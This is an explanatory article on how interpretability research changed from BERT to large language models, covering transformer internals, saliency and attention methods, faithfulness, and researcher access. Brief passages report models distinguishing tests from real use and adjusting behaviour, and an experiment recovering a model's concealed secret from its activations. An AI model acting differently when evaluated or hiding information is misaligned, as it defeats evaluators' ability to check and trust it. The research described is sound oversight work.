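# How Research on Interpreting Language Models Changed from BERT to Large Language Models

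## Language models and what it means to interpret them

A language model is a neural network that, given some words, computes how likely each possible word is to fill a gap or come next. Its designers choose the network's structure and how to train it. Training then sets the weights, which are millions or billions of internal numbers that nobody writes by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs.

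From roughly 2018 to 2021, the BERT era, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) mostly studied Google's model BERT and its relatives, usually after retraining them for one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. When much larger models that write text appeared, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, many researchers took up new methods, and a second community, with roots in AI safety and the study of image models, began asking similar questions. But the older and newer models share one architecture, and most of the methods from both periods read or alter the same few quantities inside it.

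### From tokens to a prediction

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced that architecture, the transformer, in *Attention Is All You Need* and tested it mainly on machine translation. Before the network processes a sentence such as "The film was not good", a program splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. For simplicity, we will treat each of the five words in the example as one token.

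Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. In the smaller version of BERT, the list is 768 numbers long. The model adds to it a second vector for the token's position in the sentence, so "The film was not good" enters the network as five vectors. At this point the vector for "good" doesn't reflect the "not" and is the same as it would be in "The film was very good".

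The five vectors then go through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller BERT, and each layer adds something to each vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel because layers take their input from it and add their output back, while the stream itself does no processing. The numbers a model computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input, unlike its weights. Researchers also call the vector for one token at one layer a hidden state.

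Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which carries information from one position to another. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, twelve per layer in the smaller BERT. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight for every position $j$ it can draw on, and then a weighted sum:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

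Here $x_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, the four matrices $W$ are that head's parameters, and $d_h$ is the length of the shorter vectors the head works with (64 in BERT). The softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. If a head at the position of "good" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not", most of what it adds to the vector for "good" is a transformed copy of the vector for "not". After that, the vector for "good" differs from the one "good" would have in a favourable review. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head takes information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it passes on.

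The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It is made of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the smaller BERT. Neuron $u$ multiplies the hidden state by its own input weights and puts the result through a simple nonlinear function $g$; in the original transformer, $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The number that comes out, $n_u$, is the neuron's activation, and it determines how much of the neuron's output vector the layer adds to the stream:

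$$n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

A neuron might have a high activation at "good" after "not" and an activation near zero at "good" after "very", though researchers still argue about whether real neurons behave this neatly. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for these values and calls the entries of other vectors "units" or "dimensions". One mathematical reason for the distinction is that $g$ acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron might mean something by itself. In the residual stream, one could rotate all the vectors and adjust the matrices that use them without changing any output, so an individual entry of a hidden state has no special status.

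After the last layer the model turns a hidden state back into words. Given "The film was not", a model that writes text multiplies the final vector at "not" by one more matrix, $W_U$, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary; a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Since all the components only ever added to the stream, the scores split into a sum:

$$\text{scores} = x^{0} W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head}\; W_U + \sum_{\text{layers}} \text{FFN}\; W_U$$

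where $x^0$ is the vector that entered the first layer. A researcher can therefore ask how much one particular head added to the score of "good". The answer needs some care. Transformers also rescale their vectors between steps (layer normalisation), and the split is exact only if one treats that scaling as fixed. It also counts direct contributions alone. An early head may matter mainly because it changes the input of a later one, and in this sum the later head gets the credit.

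### BERT and GPT

BERT differs from the GPT family mainly in its training task and the direction of its attention. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT to restore missing words by picking 15% of the tokens in each text at random and having the model predict the originals. They replaced only 80% of the chosen tokens with a marker meaning "masked", because the marker never appears when people later use the model. They replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the last 10% unchanged. To fill the gap in "The film was ___ good", BERT uses the words on both sides of it.

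This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that is good at filling gaps and little else. Devlin and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task by adding one output layer and continuing to train all the weights on labelled examples. For classifying text as positive or negative, the new layer has 1,536 weights, compared with the 110 million already in the smaller BERT model. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single specialised Google processor. The smaller model then labelled 93.5% of sentences correctly on SST-2, a benchmark drawn from film reviews.

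GPT-style models predict the next token, and each position can draw only on itself and the positions to its left. In the running example, the hidden state at "film" cannot reflect the verdict that comes three words later. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) calls BERT-style models "masked" and GPT-style models "autoregressive". Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, and the two architectures were nearly identical apart from the restriction on attention.

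The larger difference was in scale and use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, 96 layers and hidden states of 12,288 numbers. Brown and colleagues wrote the task into the input, called the prompt, without fine-tuning the model, so no weights changed. Some prompts contained only an instruction, while others included worked examples, typically 10 to 100. To classify the running example, one would type a question such as "Is this review positive or negative?", add the sentence, and see whether the model continues with "negative". Brown and colleagues left open whether a model used this way learns the task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, which is a question for interpretability.

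The smaller BERT has 36,864 neurons. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million, assuming four neurons per entry of the hidden state, a ratio that Elhage and colleagues call typical.

### One prediction or the whole model

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want to know why it produced a particular output or how it works in general. Researchers call the first kind a local explanation. If a classifier labeled "The film was not good" negative, a local explanation might give each word a score, with "not" scoring highest. An explanation of how the model works in general might describe which heads and neurons handle negation in any sentence, and how they do it.

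A high score for "not" does not show how the classifier uses the word. The classifier may get the running example right because it combines "not" with the adjective that follows. It may instead have learned that "not" is more common in bad reviews, in which case "not" would still get the highest score, but the classifier would get "The film was not bad" wrong. Barez and colleagues make the broader point that two models can behave identically on a test set but compute their answers in very different ways, one robustly and the other through a brittle shortcut.

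A local explanation accounts for one prediction. A BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment makes one prediction for a whole text, while a GPT-style model predicts one token at a time, with a separate pass through the network for each. A one-paragraph answer contains about a hundred tokens, so a local explanation covers much less of what a large language model does than of what a sentiment classifier does.

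### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two easily confused senses in which an explanation can be good. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

They illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights words in the input as a heat map. It highlights random content words, such as "film" or "good", when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with this tool than without it because they trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights. Yet the highlights are unrelated to the model's computation. (They don't explain how the system would know which answers are right, but any correlation between sensible-looking highlights and correct answers would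 have the same effect.) The tool would score well in a study that measured only how well users performed.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's more serious case, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here.

It follows that asking people to rate explanations cannot establish faithfulness. If the raters already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with the words that human annotators marked as important fails for much the same reason, because it measures what a person would have used. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' actual tests rested on three assumptions, mostly unstated:

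- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. A method that explains them differently is then unfaithful.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly on them. Explanations that jump about between near-identical sentences are then unfaithful.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the words with the highest scores should then change the prediction.

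None of these assumptions is safe. Barez and colleagues' observation about identical behaviour directly contradicts the first. The running example is a problem for the third, because deleting "not" makes the review positive but also changes how much "good" contributes, and in which direction. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse the assumptions either. They objected that researchers kept using them to show that methods were not perfectly faithful, which is true of any method, since every explanation simplifies and so must be wrong on some inputs. They wanted researchers to ask instead how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input. Much of the later argument over methods is about that question, even where the participants do not use the word "faithful".

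### Correlation and intervention

Suppose a researcher runs ten thousand reviews through a model and finds a neuron whose activation is high whenever an adjective follows "not". This correlational evidence shows that information about negation is present at that point in the network, but not that anything later in the network uses it. The model might produce its output some other way.

To find out whether the neuron affects the prediction, the researcher has to intervene by setting its activation to zero, or to the value it had on "The film was very good", then running the rest of the computation and checking whether the output moves from negative towards positive. If it does, the neuron has a causal effect on this prediction. Such experiments are unusually easy on neural networks, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that these networks allow more rigorous intervention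 than the human brain does. Some researchers reserve the word "mechanistic" for causal work on a model's internals, though others use it far more loosely.

Barez and colleagues place the common methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal. A classifier that detects a property in activations is correlational, but researchers can make the test causal by altering the direction the classifier found and checking what happens to the output.

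Causal evidence also has limits. An effect shows that a component matters, but not whether it is the main route to a behaviour or one of several. A component may also matter even if switching it off has no effect, because later components sometimes compensate for it. Barez and colleagues stress that changing a behaviour is a much weaker achievement than identifying the mechanism behind it. Researchers still use correlational methods partly because they require few resources and help identify where an intervention is worth trying.

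### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

- 2016: NLP researchers are already publishing focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks, by Saphra and Wiegreffe's account.
- June 2017: Vaswani and colleagues introduce the transformer.
- October 2018: Devlin and colleagues present BERT.
- 1 November 2018: The first workshop on interpreting neural networks for NLP meets in Brussels; its proceedings are *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018).
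- March to May 2020: OpenAI researchers start the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image models, and Brown and colleagues present GPT-3.
- 22 December 2021: Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, carry the Circuits approach over to transformer language models.
- Mid-2024: Sparse autoencoders, second networks that break activations into simpler parts, now work on models with billions of weights, according to Barez and colleagues.
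- 1 December 2025: Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announce Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly useful problems.
- 3 December 2026: Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work likely to pay off at once or within 18 months.

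## How the models and the questions changed

A fine-tuned BERT classifier takes a text and scores each label its designers chose in advance. Most explanation methods of the BERT era relied on this setup. Several of the questions they were used to answer become ambiguous or meaningless when the model instead writes text in response to a prompt.

### One review, two models

Take "The film was not good" again. A BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews turns the sentence into two scores, $z_{\text{neg}}$ and $z_{\text{pos}}$. With only two labels, the softmax simplifies to

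$$p(\text{negative}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{neg}}-z_{\text{pos}})}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so "Why negative?" and "Why negative rather than positive?" are the same question.

A GPT-style model given the prompt "Is this review positive or negative?", followed by the review, might write "Negative", "The review is negative" or "Lukewarm at best". The researcher first has to decide which token counts as the answer. If it is the last word of "The review is negative", the model selected it from tens of thousands of possible tokens, and many things made it likely: an adjective fits after "is", the word appears in the question, and the review is unfavourable. A single score for each input word combines all this evidence.

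Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, demonstrated the problem on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the model predicts "barking". Standard saliency methods usually gave the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That accounts for the "-ing" but not for the choice of "barking" over "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig's remedy was to name an alternative, the foil, and explain the preference for the predicted token over it. In the simplest version, they erase one input token at a time:

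$$S(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

Here $q$ is the model's output for a token, $y_t$ is the predicted token, $y_f$ is the foil, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token $i$ zeroed out. The score is high if erasing token $i$ lowers the model's output for the predicted token more than for the foil. For example, "dog" raises the score of "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" raises it when the foil is "walking".

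For the film review, choosing "positive" as the foil gives a question close to the one asked about the fine-tuned classifier. But "mixed" and "long" are also possible foils, and each may need a different explanation. The researcher has to supply the alternatives for a prompted model because it doesn't have the classifier's fixed set of labels.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. They wrote rules to find the word elsewhere in the sentence that determines which version is correct. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves". Contrastive scores generally ranked such words higher than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores did not always do better than random numbers. This is partly a test of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a model could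 predict the right word from evidence that a grammarian would not use.

The classifier's input is the review alone, while a prompted model's input also includes the rest of the prompt and the words it has already written, so its accuracy at sentiment can only be measured for a particular prompt. Researchers can't ask what fine-tuning for sentiment changed, because nobody fine-tuned the model for sentiment. They can, however, ask the model for its reasons. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) call this a major opportunity but warn that the reasons may be baseless.

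Questions about mechanism carry over better to large language models. Researchers can still ask which attention heads carry information from "not" to "good", and the answer may be more useful than before because the model also uses the same weights to translate, summarise and answer questions. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who used to focus on sentiment classification, said in an oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025) that the task itself had become peripheral as the field turned to generating text.

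### What outsiders could inspect

Google released BERT openly, so anyone with a suitable computer could read and alter its activations. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. Outside researchers paid to send it text over the internet and got back text and, at most, the probabilities of some likely tokens. They could therefore use almost none of the methods that read or change a model's internals, even though GPT-3 was the model they most wanted to understand.

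*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) names these degrees of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as token probabilities or selected activations, and sometimes the ability to fine-tune. White-box access includes all activations and gradients (how the output would respond to small changes in the input or weights).

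Many academics doubted that work on a black box was science. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that colleagues frowned for a while on papers primarily about GPT-3, a private product that they had to pay to use. Some called such work "API science", after the interface used to access the models. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Most were sceptical of experiments on black-box models. One interviewee from industry disagreed, comparing large models to the Large Hadron Collider, which many people can use even though few can build one. Gururaja and colleagues point out that the collider is a public project, unlike most large language models.

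Open-weight models let outside researchers examine a model's internals again. In 2021, EleutherAI, a research collective that began as a group of volunteers, released GPT-J, which has six billion weights. In 2023, it released the Pythia family, with copies of each model saved at many points during training. Meta released the first Llama models the same year, and by 2024 the largest Llama model had 405 billion weights.

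Downloading a model of that size is much easier than experimenting on it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that laboratories with high-end processors could study models of up to 70 billion weights, but that a model with 530 billion needs about a terabyte of processor memory, spread over several machines. The paper also examines 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing yields about 25%. Cost and engineering probably explain part of this, but some researchers choose small models because their mechanisms are easier to trace.

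The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, lets researchers share the large models instead. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary code, and NDIF's software, NNsight, converts it into a list of operations to insert into the model's computation. NDIF runs these operations on a copy of the model that is already loaded and serving other users, then returns only the results the researcher requested. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues force three neurons in a Llama model to high values while it processes "The truth is the", and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The same few lines of code work on a laptop or on NDIF's servers. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-weight Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J among the models available.

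Outsiders can now inspect every activation of an open-weight model, but seldom its training data. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo in 2024 as a fully open alternative. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, complained to Quanta Magazine that researchers mostly study models whose training data they cannot see, which makes them "LLM-ologists" more than scientists. Without the data, interpretability researchers have difficulty telling whether a model derived an answer or repeated it from the training data.

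For closed models, outsiders have gained much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that such access is no longer enough to detect deception, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adjust their behaviour. If so, good behaviour during a test is weak evidence of good behaviour in real use, which gives evaluators a reason to examine a model's internals that they did not have with BERT.

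### How NLP researchers experienced the change

Gururaja and colleagues found that researchers described their field as moving in cycles. After a breakthrough, many people apply the new method to every available task. When the easy gains run out, others look for the method's flaws, and interpretability belongs to this more exploratory phase. BERT fits the pattern well. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, cited it, and a large literature examined how it worked. On this account, the next breakthrough arrived while researchers were still doing much of that work.

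The 19 current and former NLP researchers in the oral history remember the change as abrupt. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on his former students' dissertation topics and concluded that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems people were working on disappeared within a day of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. McCoy said that competitors often overtake individual projects, but ChatGPT eliminated entire types of research. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen was unconcerned because she did not think anyone had solved language.

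These accounts rely on memory, and both sets of interviews favour people who stayed in research long enough to become prominent. The reaction was also less new than it felt. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues date a first era of large language models to 2005, when researchers built very large statistical models for machine translation, and draw on it for guidance on what to do next. In *Has It All Been Solved?* (2023), Ignat, Jin and colleagues at the University of Michigan answered anxious doctoral students with a list of 45 open research directions, including how children learn language from far less text than a model needs.

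Counts of words in papers provide a check on the recollections. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, analysed 7,650 papers from ten major NLP conferences between 2020 and 2023. The proportion that mentioned language models rose from 35% to 84%. Meanwhile, the models behind the phrase changed:

| Share of all model names mentioned | EMNLP 2020 | EMNLP 2023 |
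|---|---|---|
| BERT and models derived from it | 55% | 25% |
| GPT family | 5% | 30% |
| Recurrent networks (an older design) | 20% | 2% |

A statement about "language models" from 2020 is therefore often about BERT. Zhu and Rzeszotarski also found that papers used the general term far more often from 2022 onwards, but did not name specific models more often. Authors were drawing more conclusions about language models as a class.

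The replacement was uneven. In the quarter of language-model papers that used the general term least, BERT's family still accounted for more than 40% of the mentions in 2023. These papers often used a model as a tool for some other purpose. Mentions are an imperfect measure, since a paper can name BERT without running it, but they suggest that research on BERT declined faster than its use as a tool.

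### From grammar to facts, refusal and deception

In the BERT era, many researchers studied what a model had learned about language, such as parts of speech, sentence structure and the senses of words. Subject-verb agreement was a popular test from 2016. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must match "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet", so a program that looks only at neighbouring words will get it wrong.

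*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformers, published up to July 2025. The number of papers per year rose quickly after BERT, peaked in 2022 and then fell. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Studies that trained probes on BERT-style models dropped from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, which Graichen and colleagues link to an influential critique of probing. But BERT was becoming less popular at the same time, so the counts cannot separate the two causes.

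Research topics changed partly because newer models could do things that raised new questions. A model that completes "The capital of France is" has to produce a fact, and researchers began to look for where it stores such facts. Singh and colleagues list this work alongside research on circuits for specific tasks, such as working out which person in a sentence receives an object. A sentiment classifier can only output one of two labels, but developers then trained chat models to decline harmful requests, so researchers could ask what inside the model triggers a refusal.

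Deception also requires a model that writes to someone, and a difference between what it writes and what its activations contain. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic took activations from a model trained to keep a word secret and gave them to another model trained to answer questions about activations. The second model named the word.

The standard of evidence changed along with the questions. Researchers studying subject-verb agreement know the right answer in advance, because a linguist can mark the subject of any sentence. Nobody can label deception in ordinary transcripts as confidently, so researchers often train a model to have a secret. They then have to argue that this secret resembles the deception they are worried about.

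### What became of the linguistic questions

Interest in the linguistic questions declined before anyone had fully answered them. Graichen and colleagues conclude that transformers have learned a good deal of syntax, since 85% of the probing studies they checked recovered it from hidden states. Models do less well where grammar depends on meaning, as with words such as "ever" that usually need a negation. It is much less clear how models use what they have learned, because only 19% of the studies intervened on the model rather than just observing it.

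In July 2026 the computational linguist Phil Resnik said at ACL, his field's main conference, that the field was suffering a "success catastrophe". He argues in a summary reprinted in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* (2026) that treating language as a means of input and output for AI systems has overwhelmed the study of "language as language". The imbalance he describes is real, but the remaining research on language itself has become more ambitious, partly because it has adopted the newer causal methods.

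Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject-verb agreement in copies of the Pythia models saved during training. After 512 training steps, the models always preferred singular verbs. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the one-billion-weight model handled 99% of test pairs correctly. Its accuracy then stayed high, but its mechanism kept changing in ways that its outputs alone would not have revealed. Two attention heads carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb early in training, and a different head did so later. The set of neurons needed for at least half of the effect shrank from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then grew to 41 by step 50,000. In the finished model, Yao and colleagues could trace the main route through 18 neurons and one head.

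Other researchers use models to form hypotheses about language itself. English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but find "I know what she hates art and loves" odd, though the two have much the same structure. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) compared human ratings of such sentences with the preferences of 25 models and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. In three small models, they then searched for directions in the activations along which swapping in values from another sentence changes the prediction. The models used the same mechanism for the acceptable sentences as for simple ones like "I know what she saw", and partly blocked that mechanism in the odd ones. In unrelated text, the blocking direction separated uses of "and" that relate two events from uses that merely list them. Boguraev and Mahowald propose that people may also represent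 "and" in two ways, which psycholinguists could test.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, also found a shared mechanism for sentences in which a word like "what" fills a later gap, but none for words like "ever". They report that the search Boguraev and Mahowald used can overfit to a narrow set of sentences. Activation patching, which replaces activations without training anything, carried over to new sentences. Boguraev and Mahowald partly guarded against overfitting by testing on verb phrases they had left out of training and by running the same search with the labels reversed.

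Researchers have also used agreement to study questions outside linguistics. To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model needs information about a word it has not yet written. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) therefore uses this choice, along with the choices between "is" and "are" and between the Spanish "el" and "la", to study whether large models plan ahead.

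## Saliency scores and the dispute over attention as explanation

In the BERT era, researchers usually explained a classifier's output with a heat map that shaded each word of the input according to its supposed contribution. Some based the shading on saliency scores, which they calculated from the classifier's behaviour. Others used the attention weights, which the model already computes. By 2019 there were good reasons to doubt both kinds of map, but researchers argued more about attention.

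### Four ways to score a word

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to "negative" for "The film was not good", and let $x_i$ be the vector for word $i$. The gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ measures how $F$ responds to a tiny change in each entry of that vector. In a linear model, an input contributes its value times its weight, so by analogy researchers multiplied the input by the gradient:

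$$S_{\text{grad}\times\text{input}}(i) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The dot product adds up the entries of the vector, which leaves one score per word.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a function of one variable to show how gradients can mislead: $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. A similar problem arises when a classifier assigns 99.9% probability to its answer, since small changes to the input hardly change that probability.

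Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The calculation takes between 20 and 300 runs of the network. It also needs a baseline, and for text Sundararajan and colleagues suggested vectors of zeros, which do not correspond to any word.

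Word deletion needs no gradients. It scores a word by removing it, running the model again and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label falls. If deleting "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.05, "not" scores 0.90. The method can underrate words that repeat each other's meaning. In "a dull, boring film", deleting either adjective leaves the other in place, so both may score close to zero.

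LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, instead deletes many random combinations of words and records the model's prediction for each altered text. It then fits a simple model to those predictions, typically a linear one with a coefficient for each word, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. LIME works on any classifier and copes better with redundant words, because some of the altered texts lack both words in a redundant pair. But a linear model with one coefficient per word cannot represent how "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

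### Scoring the scores

With several methods producing different heat maps, researchers needed a way to compare them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer, and proposed two measures of faithfulness. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted label, and $r$ the words that a method picks out as the reason:

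$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the running example, and a method picks out "not good". The remaining text, "The film was", gets 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. "Not good" alone gets 0.93, so sufficiency is 0.02. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If the method had picked "film" instead, the remaining text might still get 0.94 and "film" alone 0.50, so comprehensiveness would be 0.01 and sufficiency 0.45.

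Methods that score every word do not pick out a fixed set, so DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. These are their figures for film reviews, with a classifier that combined BERT with an older kind of network:

| Method | Agreement with human markings (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
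|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the human markings on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six, so the most plausible heat maps were usually not the most faithful. However, LIME had an advantage because comprehensiveness is measured by removing words, and LIME estimates the effect of doing that.

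Deletion also faces a more general objection, which Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised about images. An altered input can look unnatural, and the score may drop simply because the training data contained nothing like it. "The was not good" is an input of that kind. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that would separate a bad explanation from a bad model or a strange input, so they turned to axioms, mathematical properties that any reasonable method should have, including completeness.

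### Sanity checks and an impossibility theorem

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heat map depended on the model at all, which is a weaker requirement than being right. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. An explanation of what the original network learned should look very different for either of these networks.

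Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients had mixed results. The signs of their scores became random almost at once, but the bird in the photograph was still visible because both methods multiply by the input, which copies the image into the map. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, gave similar pictures.

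The same could happen with text. A map that highlights "waste" in a hostile film review looks right to a reader whether or not the classifier used the word. But the results of these checks depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated them on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation then passed as well. A method may fail on ordinary photographs partly because they contain only one obvious thing to highlight.

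The axioms ran into trouble too. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that satisfy completeness together with linearity, a condition on models whose inputs do not interact. If such a model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, linearity requires that the score of input $j$ depend on $f_j$ alone. For a single baseline $x'$, completeness then fixes the score:

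$$S(j) = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$$

This formula uses only the values of $f_j$ at two points, so it doesn't show whether $f_j$ is rising, falling or flat at $x_j$. In the toy function above, integrated gradients give $x$ a score of 1 at $x=2$, even though a small change in either direction has no effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues counted the plain gradient of zero as a failure, but it is correct for someone who wants to know what a small change would do.

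Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version. For moderately complex neural networks, a user with the scores from a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls with an input, or responds to it at all, near a given example. The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method from game theory. It concerns the worst case over all the models a network could represent, so a particular trained model may be easier to explain. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight datasets of tables and images. As an example of where such mistakes can matter in practice, they cite a study of clinical trials that took scores close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome.

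The proposed remedy is to decide exactly what you want to know, then change the input and run the model many times. Researchers have since found a use for gradient methods that fits this advice. Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference between two activations to estimate, with little computation, what an intervention inside the model would do. Researchers can then carry out the most promising interventions to check the estimates.

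### "Attention is not Explanation"

Attention weights seemed to avoid these difficulties because nobody has to estimate them. The model itself uses them to set how much of each word's vector goes into the next step.

Most of the models in the dispute were not transformers. They were bidirectional LSTMs, an older type of network that passes over a text word by word in both directions, so the hidden state $h_t$ at each word can carry information from every other word. A single attention layer then combines the hidden states:

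$$\alpha_t = \operatorname{softmax}_t\big(v \cdot \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)\big), \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $q$ represents a question or second sentence, if the task has one, $\sigma$ turns the result into a prediction, and $v$, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\theta$ are learned in training. This design has one set of weights $\alpha_t$ for the whole text, which is natural to display as a heat map, whereas the smaller BERT model has 144 attention heads.

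*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested such models on question answering, sentence comparison and seven text classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes. The paper argued that if attention faithfully explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

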